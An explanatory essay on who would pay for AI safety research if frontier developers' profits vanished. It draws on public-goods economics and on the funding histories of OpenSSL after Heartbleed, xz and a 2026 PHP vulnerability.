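# Who pays for AI safety work if frontier AI profits disappear

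## Why safety work that everyone shares goes unpaid

AI safety work is research, engineering and testing that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes alignment work, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as intended, and evaluation work, which tests them for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Both need specialist staff and a great deal of computing time. Their results also help companies and people who put nothing towards the cost, which makes the work hard to fund. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in the cases of armies, trade unions and sea walls, and they can say fairly exactly when such work goes short of money and when somebody pays for it anyway.

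Much of the money for AI safety work comes from frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. If their profits disappeared, that money might too. How serious this worry is depends partly on what "profits" means, because people use the word for several different sums.

### Rent, profit and valuation

In economics, rent is income above what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. Firms usually earn it because rivals cannot match what they sell. Suppose a developer has $10 billion a year in revenue and spends $6 billion on salaries, chips and electricity, leaving an accounting profit of $4 billion. Its owners have invested $20 billion, which could earn 10% a year in another business of similar risk, so they need $2 billion a year to keep their money in the company. The other $2 billion of profit is rent, and the company would keep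 operating without it.

A company's valuation is what investors will pay today for its expected future earnings. Investors who expect $4 billion a year forever and want a 10% return will pay $40 billion for this developer. That is $20 billion more than the owners put in, and the difference is the value of the expected rent. If a rival then releases an equally good model, the developer has to cut its prices and its revenue drops to $8 billion. It still makes $2 billion in accounting profit, but its rent is zero and its valuation has halved.

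A company can also have a huge valuation and no profit. Trout (2025), a researcher at an AI insurance company, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that many frontier developers bring in large revenues but run enormous losses. Investors cover the gap because they expect rent later, so a developer can pay for safety research years before it earns any rent. "Surplus" here means both the rent a developer earns now and the capital that investors advance in the hope of rent.

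### The argument in three premises

Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. Much safety work is a public good, so the parties who benefit from it have too little reason to pay for it themselves.
2. Frontier developers now pay for most of it out of their surplus, or donors pay for it out of wealth built on that surplus.
3. The surplus may vanish.

It follows that the work will shrink unless someone finds another payer.

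The conclusion depends on all three premises. If safety work were an ordinary input, like electricity, a developer would keep buying it even without earning any rent, because it could not sell its product otherwise. If governments paid for most safety work, developers' profits would hardly affect it. Rents that seem likely to disappear may also last. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers much safety work but not all of it, because some protects only one company's product.

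### Private, club and public goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay.

| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut out non-payers? | Software example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An hour of a consultant's time, spent repairing one company's servers | Computing time on a chip |
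| Club | No | Yes | A commercial program sold by licence | A bank of secret test questions that an evaluation company licenses to subscribers |
| Public | No | No | An open-source encryption library | A published method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests |

A public good is something that one party can use without using it up, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. Free riding means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large part of the web, allowed free riding on a large scale because anyone could copy it, and for years the project depended on small donations.

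*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI safety. Computing power, funding and talent are private goods, since what one laboratory uses another cannot. The knowledge the research produces often behaves like a public good. A company may keep a technique to itself for a while, but AI researchers have long tended to publish their work, and techniques spread. So the company that does the work bears all of the cost and gets only part of the benefit.

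These categories overlap, though, because work that makes a model more reliable, or its inner workings easier to understand, often makes it a better product too. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "safety-capability paradox". Companies can charge for the better product, which helps pay for the work. Shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easier to separate from product improvement, so by the same reasoning they have a weaker commercial case. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a shared good makes it sound like everyone's responsibility, when a handful of companies build the systems that create the risk.

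Trout distinguishes refining existing safety methods from exploring new ones. Developers have spent years refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, presumably because a better-behaved chatbot sells. Trout strongly suspects that companies do too little research into entirely new ways of building safe systems, because it costs a lot at the start and the results also benefit competitors. Trout infers this from the general economics of research spending. The closest the article comes to measuring the shortfall is a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research deserved more priority or much more, but such a survey cannot show how large the shortfall is.

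### A fix that costs $10 million

Suppose every company in an industry relies on the same software, and a weakness in it will cost them $40 million a year in expected losses (the possible losses weighted by their probabilities). Each company bears these losses in proportion to its market share. A fix costs $10 million a year because it needs ongoing work, but it saves the industry four dollars for every dollar spent.

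If one company has half the market, the $10 million fix saves it $20 million, so it pays the full cost itself and comes out $10 million ahead. The other companies get $20 million of protection for free.

If the industry instead has twenty companies with 5% each, the fix is worth $2 million to each, so none of them would spend $10 million on it alone. If they split the bill, each would pay $0.5 million and be $1.5 million better off than with no fix. But if protection grows in step with spending, one company's $0.5 million prevents $2 million of losses across the industry, and the company that paid gets back only 5% of that, or $0.1 million. Each company is therefore $0.4 million better off keeping its money, whatever the other nineteen do, so the fix does not happen.

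Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form in a 1954 article, showed that no system of decentralised prices will lead to the right amount of such a good. His reason, quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), is that each person gains by giving "false signals" and pretending to care less than they do. If the twenty companies were each billed according to what they said the fix was worth to them, they would give very low answers. This doesn't work with a private good such as bread, because a shopper who pretends not to want any doesn't get any.

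### When one member is large enough

Despite Samuelson's result, someone may still pay for shared work. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gives a test for whether one member of a group will pay the whole bill alone. The member will pay if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*, where *C* is the cost, *V* is the gain to the whole group and *F* is the member's share of that gain. In the example, *C*/*V* is 10/40, so only a company with more than a quarter of the market will buy the fix. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged", and its members do not have to organise to get the fix.

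Privileged groups still buy too little. Suppose a second $10 million would prevent a further $15 million of losses. The industry would gain $5 million by spending it, but the company with half the market would save only $7.5 million, so it stops after the first $10 million. That company also bears the entire cost for half of the benefit, a pattern Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. This must hurt more among competitors than among, say, allied countries, because the free riders can spend what they save on competing with the company that paid. Its spending also gives smaller companies that might have contributed even less reason to do so, which economists call crowding out.

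When no member's share of the benefit is large enough to make paying alone worthwhile, the outcome depends on the group's size. In what Olson calls an "intermediate" group, the members are few enough to notice who is contributing, and they may or may not reach a deal. A "latent" group, such as the businesses that use a popular open-source library, is so large that nobody notices whether any one member pays. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they look intermediate at worst, and an agreement between them is possible under Olson's theory. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) urges them to cooperate on safety research as a way out of a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even when everyone agrees a measure would help, each party has a reason to free-ride on the others' investment or cannot credibly promise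 to keep its side of a deal.

The twenty companies could sign a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs. Each company would then gain by signing, because its signature would decide whether it gets $2 million of protection for $0.5 million. Olson considered pledges of this kind and thought little of them. Every member could block the deal, so every member could demand a bribe for signing. The threat to abandon the work if one company refuses is also hard to believe, because that company knows the other nineteen would rather pay about $26,000 more each than lose the fix.

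According to Olson, large groups can get members to contribute through a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that each member receives depending on whether they contribute. Trout describes one in nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the American industry set up an institute to inspect its plants and a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A plant owner must belong to the institute to buy the insurance. Inspections protect the reputation of the whole industry, which is a public good among its members, and the insurance gives each company a reason of its own to join.

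### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

In the example, a dollar bought the same protection whoever spent it, but many shared goods do not work that way, and this changes who pays. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared the usual case, where the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, with two others. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the amount set by the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule, the amount set by the largest. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

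*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the distinction to computer systems, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of one wall depends on the combined work of all its builders, total effort counts. If the wall varies in height, attackers will come over at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

Each party gets a value *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of its own effort *x*. The probability *P* that the system works rises with the parties' combined effort, but each further unit raises it by less. A party's expected payoff is *Pv* − *cx*, so it adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it adds in expected value. How much effort a party wants therefore depends on its ratio of *v* to *c*.

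Varian finds that when reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. This can be inefficient. A bank that stands to lose a fortune may end up repairing a program that a specialist could have repaired for a tenth of the cost, because the specialist has little to lose. Adding more parties of the same kind doesn't increase the amount of work done, though it increases the amount worth doing. The order of moves also matters, because a party that can visibly commit to doing nothing may push the job onto someone who cares less, which leaves the system no more reliable than before and sometimes less. The best-shot case has the same result in Varian's model, partly because the model assumes that each further unit of effort costs a party the same however much it has already spent, so one party does everything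 in both cases.

With weakest-link goods, by contrast, effort above the lowest level adds no protection, and a party that slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so no one can free-ride. If all the parties are alike, Varian finds no shortfall, provided that they settle on the best stable outcome. Everyone doing nothing is also stable, because no one gains by being the only one to try. If the parties differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. If their costs vary, the system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with high costs.

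A code library that AI and software companies share mostly resembles the total-effort case, because another hour of review may find another bug, whoever pays for the hour. But for a product that combines hundreds of libraries, each library is one link in a chain, and the product can fail through the worst of them, however well the rest are maintained.

A safety technique is closest to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success can serve all the others and the second-best method loses most of its value once the best is public. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, in this category and suggest concentrating resources on such problems. If Hirshleifer is right, free riding should also do the most damage here, since every developer would like another one to make the discovery.

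Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Writing a good test is a best-shot problem, because one excellent test can serve every developer. Running it is a weakest-link problem, because if nine developers test their models carefully and a tenth releases a dangerous one untested, the harm still occurs. Trout similarly argues that one careless developer could set off a public backlash that ruins the careful ones too, much as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the owners of other nuclear plants. More money for the careful developers does little to solve this problem, because the money has to reach or bind the careless one.

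Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) starts from the observation that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. In its experiments, where participants took turns to contribute, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as Hirshleifer had expected. This gives some support to the ranking of the three cases, but it doesn't show whether companies that answer to shareholders would be as generous as the participants.

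### What a firm stands to lose

All of these results depend on *v*, the value that a party itself places on things going right. In the market-share example, the whole $40 million fell on the companies. If only $16 million fell on them, and the other $24 million fell on members of the public who had no way to recover it, the company with half the market would save only $8 million by fixing the weakness. It would leave the weakness alone, even though the total harm would still be $40 million.

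Courts can make companies pay for such losses when they cause them, but only up to what each company is worth. Trout lists "judgment-proof" firms, which have too few assets to cover the harm they might do, among the main distortions. Suppose the large company's $20 million expected loss comes from a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. If the company is worth only $300 million, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 2% of $300 million, or $6 million. It will not spend $10 million to avoid a $6 million expected loss, even if it has the money.

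Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a fuller model of the same motive. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, each firm holds back to protect its own future profits. In between, either can happen. Firms that give more weight to future profits hold back more readily, but the faster profits rise with capability, the greater the danger must be before firms hold back. Because safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, the result applies to restraint and not to spending on safety research.

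The developer whose rival caught up still reports a profit, even though its revenue fell from $10 billion to $8 billion. But its value fell from $40 billion to $20 billion, so it has half as much to lose in a disaster. It also no longer has the $2 billion a year that it could once have spent on safety without driving its owners away.

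## OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is the best-documented case of an industry failing to pay for protection that it shared. It is an encryption library, which is ready-made code that other programs use to encrypt data. When someone opens an "https" web page, the browser and the server use a protocol called TLS to agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send each other. In 2014, servers usually did this with OpenSSL. It was also the default encryption library on Android phones, and companies such as Cisco, IBM and VMware shipped it in their products. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told Threatpost in 2015 that most companies had no idea they were using it.

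### An unchecked length

In March 2012 the project released a version with a new feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer test whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of text and a number giving the text's length, and the second sends the same text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the text's actual length. If someone sent a four-letter word and gave its length as 1,000, the server returned the word and the next 996 characters in its memory. One message could extract up to 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could send as many as they liked. The memory might hold passwords, the tokens that keep users logged in, or the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site.

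A German doctoral student who had co-authored the heartbeat standard wrote the code. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it, missed the mistake and added the code to the library on 31 December 2011. Nobody reported the bug for 27 months, until Neel Mehta of Google's security team did so on 1 April 2014. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. On 7 April the project released a fix and the public learned of the bug, which Codenomicon's staff had named Heartbleed.

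Estimates of Heartbleed's reach depend on which sites are counted. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites a range of 24% to 55% of popular sites that used TLS. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, estimated that the bug affected 17.5% of all encrypted sites, which used about half a million certificates. A certificate confirms a site's identity and has to be replaced if someone may have stolen the site's private key. Dumitraș (2014) found that most site owners in a sample of the million most popular sites installed the fix quickly, but more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced three weeks later. Attacks began 21.5 hours after the announcement. Thieves used the bug to steal 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency and 4.5 million patients' records from an American hospital chain. *Sources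 of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024) cites estimates that the clean-up cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Two thousand dollars a year

Marquess had co-founded the OpenSSL Software Foundation, a company that raised money for the project, five years before Heartbleed. Within weeks of the disclosure, Marquess described the foundation's finances in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News reprinted in full. The foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned the rest by selling support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour, and its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. At $250 an hour, $1 million pays for 4,000 hours, or about two people working full time. Marquess gave CNN a similar estimate, saying the developers' combined labour came to perhaps two full-time workers.

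Only Henson worked on OpenSSL without another job. Walden says the project had no full-time developers, probably not counting Henson because he lived on the contract work and maintained the library alongside it. Marquess was shocked to learn that Henson had been earning less than a fifth of what Marquess made as an ordinary military consultant.

After the disclosure, about two hundred people donated money, mostly $5 or $10 each. The total came to roughly $9,000, the price of 36 hours of consulting. Marquess argued that OpenSSL needed at least half a dozen full-time developers who did not have to look for contracts, and that the companies and governments using it should pay for them.

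The contracts did not pay for review of the core code because each customer was buying something particular. Marquess lists four kinds of work:

- Support contracts bought prompt help with a customer's problem, and any fix usually went into the free library.
- Some customers paid for new features, which other users then got for free.
- Others wanted the library adapted to their own systems, which helped hardly anyone else.
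- Government buyers and their suppliers paid for validation under FIPS 140-2, an American federal standard for encryption products. Marquess thought that this work arguably made the code worse, and that it took scarce developers away from improving it.

A company that paid for a month of review of old code would have received the same library as competitors that paid nothing. Contracts generally did not fund upkeep, and Marquess could name only two notable exceptions, Qualys and PSW Group. Selling more contracts would not have solved the problem, because the foundation already had about $100,000 of signed orders that nobody was free to work on.

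Company accounting made donations even harder. Marquess pointed out that an accounts department knows how to pay for a support contract but finds giving money away bizarre. An essay in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, recommended that developers send companies regular invoices, which a sympathetic manager could file under software licences. It estimated that a dozen companies paying this way could keep a first-rate programmer on one project full time.

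### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for projects like OpenSSL. The foundation is a non-profit that companies finance so that Linus Torvalds and others can work on the Linux operating system. Ars Technica reported that thirteen companies had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for at least three years, a total of at least $3.9 million. Four of them (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Rackspace) sold cloud computing, and two (Intel and Qualcomm) designed chips. Cisco, Dell, Fujitsu, IBM, NetApp and VMware sold equipment or software to businesses, and the last was Facebook.

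Other reports gave different sums. TechRadar's *Tech giants spend big to avoid another Heartbleed* cited the BBC for a contribution of $300,000 a year from each company. The Linux Foundation's original announcement (2014) described a "multi-million dollar project" without giving a figure per company. In MPR News' *Tech giants pony up cash to help prevent another heartbleed* (2014), Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, said each company would pay $100,000 a year for at least three years, and eWeek reported the same terms. The $300,000 is therefore what each company promised over three years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure* reported. TechRadar's own total of $3 million raised also fits only the lower rate, since twelve companies paying $300,000 a year for three years would have promised $10.8 million. Time's *Google,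 Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug* gave a lower total because it counted twelve companies, as did the original announcement, which left out Qualcomm.

The thirteen large companies could see who was paying, which made them an intermediate group in Olson's sense. Zemlin reached a deal with them quickly by telephone, and told Ars Technica that most agreed before the end of the pitch and that they should have done it three years earlier. The companies had depended on OpenSSL just as much in 2011, but after Heartbleed they knew it, and somebody was asking all of them at once. Each contributor also got a seat on the steering committee, and so a say in how the money was spent. But the price was low, since $100,000 would have paid for 400 hours at OpenSSL's consulting rate.

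The steering committee chose the projects, with advice from a board that included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the cryptographer Matthew Green. It looked for underfunded software that much of the internet relied on. In May 2014 the Linux Foundation announced five more backers (Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce) and the first three projects. These were OpenSSL, OpenSSH, which encrypts remote logins to servers, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. OpenSSL got the salaries of two full-time developers, and the Open Crypto Audit Project got money to examine OpenSSL's code. Eighteen companies at $300,000 each would give $5.4 million, close to the $5.5 million that eWeek (2015) reported.

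Zemlin told eWeek, in *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*, that the initiative did not disclose how much it gave to individual projects, but one grant is public. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the initiative gave $60,000 to Werner Koch, who maintained the encryption program GNU Privacy Guard almost alone and was going broke. Within about a month, companies and individuals had pledged more than another $100,000. The foundation also began a census of hundreds of open-source projects to identify other neglected ones, based on how many systems depended on each project and how many people maintained it.

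The initiative paid OpenSSL's two developers for three years. The Linux Foundation later replaced it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a broader body for the security of open-source software. By the time of OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it had its own governing board, technical advisory council, staff and working groups.

### How OpenSSL has paid its way since

| | Paid people | Main income | Who makes the decisions |
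|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | One full-time developer, on contract income | Consulting and support contracts | A few core developers, with few written rules |
| December 2014 | Four full-time developers | The Core Infrastructure Initiative (two posts) and donations (two posts) | Fifteen project members |
| August 2023 | Eight full-time consultants, including managers | Just over 70 support contracts | A management committee |
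| End of 2025 | 21 staff at the OpenSSL Corporation, plus the OpenSSL Foundation's staff | Support contracts for the Corporation, sponsors and donors for the Foundation | Two boards with equal powers |

The new money helped OpenSSL within months. In late 2014 the team held its first in-person meeting in fifteen years, with support from the initiative, and drafted a security policy, a release strategy and a style guide. Individual donations, however, had fallen back to about $2,000 a year by the spring of 2015, Marquess told Threatpost.

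The project's leaders expected the grant to end and tried several replacements. OpenSSL (2023) explains that one-off contracts for features did not bring reliable income, and that sponsorship covered servers but was too small and unstable to fund hiring. Since 2020, support contracts have been the main source of income. Some customers want help, or fixes for old versions that the project no longer updates for the public. Others want to sell products under a version of the project's FIPS certificate that carries their own name.

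Customers must pay for these services, and their payments support a library that remains free for everyone. The work that Marquess had complained about, such as FIPS validation, became a source of income for the rest of the project. Code review now depends heavily on that income. According to OpenSSL's figures for 2025, its two organisations' own staff did 72% of code reviews, employees of other companies did 26% (Oracle alone accounted for 14%), and unaffiliated individuals did 2%. Volunteers have not left, since individuals still wrote about a fifth of the code changes, but review is now almost entirely paid work.

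This income depends on customers continuing to need help. Many of the first buyers needed it for only a year or two while they moved off an old version. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the commercial arm, reported that 86% of customers renewed in 2025, and that it nearly doubled its team to 21 and finished the year close to break-even. It used no donations or sponsorship. If one customer in seven leaves each year, it has to find replacements to keep its staff.

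The management committee that had run the project since 2017 dissolved in July 2024 (OpenSSL, *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission*, 2024). The OpenSSL Corporation now concentrates on commercial users and the OpenSSL Foundation on everyone else. Each has its own elected board, and under the OpenSSL bylaws neither outranks the other. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) lists Bloomberg, NetApp and Microsoft, all former backers of the Core Infrastructure Initiative, among its main sponsors, and says that gifts from them and others allowed it to expand its paid staff. SPI (2025), a non-profit that holds money for free-software projects, invited OpenSSL to join so that SPI could accept donations on the project's behalf.

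### Did poverty cause the bug?

Many people concluded from Heartbleed that OpenSSL had almost no money, so almost nobody checked its code, and a serious mistake got in and stayed there. The evidence of neglect is good. Almost 1,500 reported issues were open at the time. Rich Salz, an engineer at the internet company Akamai who later joined the team, told Threatpost that a contributor might wait three months for a response to a patch. Champion and Hill add that reports about the dangers of OpenSSL's custom memory management apparently sat unsorted for a long time before Heartbleed was disclosed. Coverity, a tool that scans source code for errors, had been detecting bugs in the library since 2006, but Walden found no mention of it in the project's records of code changes between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after the disclosure.

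Walden also measured what changed when help arrived. The project's volunteers and paid staff had been making about 46 changes to the code a month, and the monthly number rose by about 122. In early 2015 the team reformatted the whole library and deleted about a tenth of it. Before Heartbleed, people had reported an average of four vulnerabilities a year. Between 2014 and 2016 they reported 91, only five of which were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 had already been in the library, some for years, and went unreported until enough people looked.

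Still, a lack of money does not fully explain this bug. OpenSSL's old, tangled code discouraged new contributors, but the faulty lines were new when Henson reviewed them. It mattered more that the developers wrote OpenSSL in C, which, unlike Java, does not stop a program from reading past the end of a piece of data. Money was a factor here too, because replacing C throughout a large library would have been expensive, but plenty of rich companies were also writing encryption code in C.

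Weak review is a less convincing explanation for Heartbleed than it seems, because the developer who knew OpenSSL best reviewed the heartbeat code. In July 2014 the project began requiring a core team member to approve every change, but the heartbeat code would have met that requirement. The project did not require two approvals until 2017.

Better testing had a stronger chance of catching the mistake. The affected version had fewer than 50 unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time, and by 2019 the current version had 152. Walden cites the software security expert David Wheeler, who thought that fuzzing might have exposed the bug. Fuzzing feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input, and here it would have been combined with a tool that detects reads from the wrong part of memory. It later found all sixteen OpenSSL vulnerabilities for which the report records a method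 of discovery. But somebody has to set up such tests and deal with what they find, so the lack of testing may have come from the lack of staff.

OpenSSL's developers may also have been bad at accepting free help. An anonymous programmer complained to Ars Technica that the project had never considered some of their patches. Theo de Raadt, who founded the OpenBSD operating system, chose to start a separate version of the library called LibreSSL, and Google made its own, BoringSSL, for Chrome and Android. But an overworked team is also slow to deal with patches, which looks much like indifference from outside.

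The strongest evidence against blaming Heartbleed on OpenSSL's poverty is that its richest users also missed the bug. Anyone could read the code, and Marquess notes that multinational companies, government agencies and academic researchers all had the chance to find it. Schneier, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, observes that thousands of large companies used the software for free and that none took the time to review it after its release. These companies had money for a review in 2012, but each had little reason to spend it on OpenSSL. Money also does not guarantee good code. Marquess mentions the "goto fail" bug in encryption code from Apple, which could afford any reviewer it wanted.

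Walden's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of money from that of attention, because both arrived in April 2014 and there is no similar unfunded project to compare with. Google's fuzzing service, which cost OpenSSL nothing, found nine of the sixteen vulnerabilities with a recorded discovery method, while only one vulnerability report credits the audit that the initiative paid for. The clean-up and the new rules are easier to credit to the hired developers, because volunteers had left this dull work undone for fifteen years. Champion and Hill found that Debian software packages with more contributors were, if anything, more likely to be of low quality relative to their importance. However, troubled packages may attract contributors, and the finding concerns the number of contributors, not their pay.

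The lack of paid maintenance therefore explains well why so many flaws piled up in OpenSSL and why nobody found them sooner, but it explains the heartbeat mistake itself less well. Half a dozen full-time developers might have given Henson a second reviewer and a fuzzer, and the reviewer or the fuzzer would have had a decent chance of finding the missing check before March 2012, or at least before April 2014. Evidence from a single project can't show that this would have happened.

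## Critical software kept up by a few people: the PHP case of 2026

OpenSSL now has a staff, but one or two people still look after much of the software that other systems depend on. In October 2026, sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet* examined the change history of 23 pieces of software that phones, browsers and servers rely on. In 11 of them, only one or two people had made ten or more changes in the previous year.

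One of the eleven is the time zone database, a text file of every clock rule that a government has announced. About four billion phones use it to work out local time. Paul Eggert, who teaches computer science at UCLA, maintains it in his spare time and made 218 of the year's 251 changes. Tim Parenti, whom Eggert requested as a backup in 2020, made another 28. A single maintainer wrote 98% of the changes to libjpeg-turbo, which opens JPEG images on Android phones and in Chrome, and at one point had general funding for only eight to ten hours of work a month.

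Denis Pushkarev still writes 95% of the changes to core-js, which lets old browsers run new JavaScript. When he spent about ten months of 2020 in prison after a fatal road accident, work on the code almost stopped, while downloads nearly doubled. Most of the new users probably didn't know they were relying on his work.

Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) also checked whether the projects had support from two grant-makers, the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency and the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega fund, or from two donation sites, Open Collective and GitHub Sponsors. Eight projects had nothing from any of the four, including the time zone database, xz, zlib and bash. They may still have other funding. SQLite is also among the eight, and its team funds its own work. The best-funded one-person project was sudo, the command that gives users administrator rights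 on a Mac or a Linux server. Todd Miller has maintained it since the early 1990s and announced in February 2026 that it needed a sponsor. After The Register covered the appeal, the project's donations reached about $61,700 a year on Open Collective. At the rate that OpenSSL's developers charged for consulting in 2014, this would buy 247 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.

Press coverage overstated these results. According to the headline of *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026), nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid people. But the count covered 23 hand-picked projects and measured code changes, not salaries. A mature program may also need so few changes that only one person makes ten in a year, which would be a sign of good health. The count is better evidence of how few people know each program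 well enough to repair it in an emergency.

### Log4Shell and xz

Two earlier emergencies showed the risks of relying on unpaid maintainers. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable program by getting it to log a particular line of text, and programs log text from strangers all the time. The volunteers who maintained the library had day jobs, and they had to write the fixes in a hurry while some of the world's largest companies waited. Other maintainers then had to find out whether their own software used Log4j. Gary Gregory, who maintains several Java packages, described this "usual panic mode" to Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, after a similar scare in 2024 took up a few days.

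That scare came from xz, a compression tool on almost every Linux server. Lasse Collin maintained it alone and without pay, and told its mailing list in June 2022 that poor health had limited the work. For months, accounts new to the list had been complaining about slow progress, while a contributor called Jia Tan sent useful fixes. Collin gradually shared control. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows Jia Tan joining the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and adding changes directly to the code by the end of December. In February 2024 Jia Tan released versions of xz that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into Linux servers. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it on 29 March, after noticing that logins were using too much processor time. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted those versions.

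The security blog post *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes a multi-year operation that seems to have targeted Collin, the lone engineer in charge. A paid colleague would have left him with less reason to accept a stranger's help, but nobody has paid for one since. Linux Stans reports that the October count found no new money for xz, and Collin wrote 97% of its changes in 2025. Heartbleed led to the Core Infrastructure Initiative within weeks, but it cost companies a great deal, whereas Freund caught the xz backdoor before it cost them much.

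### How the PHP repair stalled

PHP is a programming language for building web pages. Facebook, WordPress, Wikipedia and Etsy all use it or started on it, and nearly 70% of websites run on it, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). The PHP Foundation, a non-profit funded by donations and grants, pays developers to work on the language. Elizabeth Barron, its executive director, told Reuters that it had one full-time employee, Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). A separate security team of volunteers and foundation-paid developers handles reports of flaws.

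The 2026 emergency traces back to 2024, when a public grant from the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years, carried out by the French security company Quarkslab. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer on contract to the foundation, while fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, noticed signs of another in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Somebody suggested that an attacker might be able to use it, but no one found a way, and the audit had turned up other problems whose effects were already clear.

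The security team wrote several repairs, but each had a drawback. One would have broken existing PHP programs. Another might have given attackers a new way to take sites offline. A third needed changes to many extensions, which are add-ons that outside developers maintain, and the team saw no way to coordinate all those developers. The team made decisions by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well had plenty of other work. Work on the repair stopped and restarted over many months.

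Press accounts of this differ slightly. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that officials decided not to act in 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a team that could not agree on how to make the repair, which fits the foundation's own version better.

In 2026 the foundation put more effort into security. Early in the year it worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was then the strongest at security work. In May it set up an Ecosystem Security Team alongside the existing one, and in July it hired a developer to help with reports. It also got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, under which the security company Calif began an audit on 30 July.

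Twelve days later, on 11 August, a researcher at Calif reported that the memory problem from 2024 let an attacker run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same fault that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The foundation says these reports made the fault's full effect clear. Its whole security staff put the repair first from 11 August. Several people worked on it full time, and by the end they were working through weekends and around the clock.

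### The release in October

The team planned to publish the repair on Thursday 22 October. Linux distributors and hosting companies had received it in advance, in confidence, so they could prepare updates. On the afternoon of 20 October, the identification numbers of two flaws, the memory fault and a related one, began to circulate online, along with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10 instead of the real 9.2. The team brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. That evening Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread. Early on 21 October the software company Chainguard released versions of PHP containing the repair, several hours ahead of everyone else according to the foundation, so attackers could study the repair while other users were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

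An embargo like this is a weakest-link good, because the secret lasts only as long as the least careful participant keeps it. Giving more distributors the fix early lets more users update at once, but it also makes a leak more likely.

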